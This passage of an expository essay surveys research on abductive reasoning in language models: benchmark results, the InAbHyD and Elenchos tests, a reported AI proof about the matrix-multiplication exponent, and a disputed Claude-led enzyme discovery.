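The easiest tests offer a choice of explanations. In one from 2020, the reader gets the beginning and end of a short story and picks which of two events happened in between. Sood and colleagues report scores for people, the model that the test's creators trained, and the newer Llama 3.1. The other two scores come from *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), which used 50 of the stories.

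| Who chose | Share right |
|---|---|
| Model from 2020 | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 86.2% |
| Jev (2026) | 86.7% |
| People | 91.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (2026) | 94.0% |

The models' training data may have included some of these stories, and 50 stories are too few to show that Gemini is better than people. Jev is a decision system, not a language model, and Salimi and colleagues used it only to choose between given answers. Its score suggests that a system can do well on this test without being able to write an explanation.

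Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, ask models to produce the explanations themselves. Their test, InAbHyD, describes an invented world with made-up kinds of creatures, hides some of the facts about it, and asks for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. Because the worlds are invented, a model can't have read the answers. Sun and Saparov prefer explanations in which a few hypotheses do a lot of work:

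quality = average uses of each proposed hypothesis / average uses in the simplest answer

In an example with real animals, the simplest answer explains everything with three hypotheses, each used three times. One of them is that all rodents are mammals. A clumsier answer says separately that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals. It also says that all cats are hairy, which is unnecessary because it already says that all mammals are. Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, so the average is 2 instead of 3 and the quality is 0.67.

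Sun and Saparov tested Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and a version of Llama that had learned from DeepSeek's R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models were highly accurate in simple worlds with one hypothesis to find. They did much worse in complex worlds with several, and sometimes gave clumsy answers that still explained everything. Those answers were still hypotheses, so the models were guessing, though less elegantly than they might have.

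*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) presents a test called Elenchos, in which a model compares a formal system with a copy whose rules may have changed. Suppose a calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 instead of 14. Its rules have changed, but it might be working from left to right or doing all additions first. Trying 2 × 3 + 4 would tell these apart, because the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 14. The leading and mid-range models in the study often recognised that a system had changed but had trouble identifying how. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them.

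*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reported that GPT and Llama models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction. An earlier survey led by Salimi, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), concluded that abduction in language models was still at an early stage.

In November 2026, Salimi and colleagues tested eight models on 27 sets of problems. The models included GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, but none was among the strongest available by then. On one set of medical cases, where the model had to come up with the diagnosis itself, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 62% of the time when it answered directly and 66% when it wrote out its reasoning. On a set of problems about scientific hypotheses, its score fell from 78.7% to 71.3% when it wrote out its reasoning.

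In another task, the models received evidence about a cyberattack a few items at a time and named the likely attackers after each batch. They rarely changed their first answer. People often cling to a first guess too. The researchers had also turned the models' built-in reasoning off or down for this task, so the models might normally do better. But rarely revising a hypothesis is poor research, even if the hypothesis was a real guess.

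Salimi and colleagues had another language model mark most of the written explanations by comparing them with an accepted answer, so a model that thought of a better explanation could get no credit for it. This is a sensible way to mark a diagnosis, but even a perfect score on a test like this wouldn't show that a model can think of something nobody has thought of before.

### Answering questions and posing them

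Results from 2026 are better evidence about new ideas, because nobody had the answers beforehand. One concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The usual method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the minimum to be 2. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the minimum is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). When n is 1,000, n³ is a billion, n to the power 9/4 is about 5.6 million, and n² is a million.

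People had posed this question decades earlier, so the AI did not have to find the problem, but they had not supplied the answer. If the AI had followed what most experts had written, it would have favoured 2, just as the human games that AlphaGo learned from counted against move 37. Floridi and colleagues' account of models as continuing text in a likely way does not explain this result very well. Zahavy's does better, since he already allows that machines can prove theorems. Even so, a proof this hard is unlikely to come from deduction alone. Before proving that no method beats 9/4, someone has to decide to try that instead of looking for a faster method, and that decision is a guess if a person makes it.

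A result in biology is harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic had said that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that the company's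 biology team can't see them.

The dispute is about which sense of "told" applies. If the Copenhagen result somehow reached the agents, somebody had told them the answer. If people pointed them to the right part of the databases, those people had told them roughly where to look and deserve much of the credit. If neither happened, two groups made the same discovery independently, which is common in science and doesn't reduce the credit due to either. In any case, the agents found something that needs explaining, but as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, and a hypothesis about their purpose was still to come.

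In both cases, people had at least chosen the general problem. Peirce thought that machines would always need this, because they have no initiative. Sood and colleagues make a related point about what triggers abduction. Le Verrier was responding to a surprising orbit, whereas most of the creative programs they reviewed respond to an event in the software. For example, The Painting Fool, a program that makes art, starts its abduction when someone has finished entering rectangles, rather than in response to anything surprising.

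Some programs propose their own research projects, including the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Sood and colleagues doubt the quality of such projects. Language models judged the AI Scientist's papers, and a separate study of AI-generated research ideas found unrealistic assumptions and unsuitable comparisons. Zahavy objects that the AI Scientist only recombines existing concepts. But Le Verrier also combined existing concepts, a planet and Newton's law, so the objection is a stronger reason to doubt that such a program could match Einstein than to doubt that it could do ordinary research.

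The episode with Claude and the figure falls somewhere in between, because a person asked whether anything else looked like the figure, but Claude answered with a hypothesis that the person had not mentioned. Farmer proposes a test with thirty scientific figures to find out whether models can do this regularly. Some figures would have known matches in other fields, but the models wouldn't be told about these matches. Others would be decoys, such as lines with an arrowhead at only one end, which look similar but don't have the same symmetry. The scoring would penalise a false match more heavily than a missed one, so a model that guessed every time would do badly.
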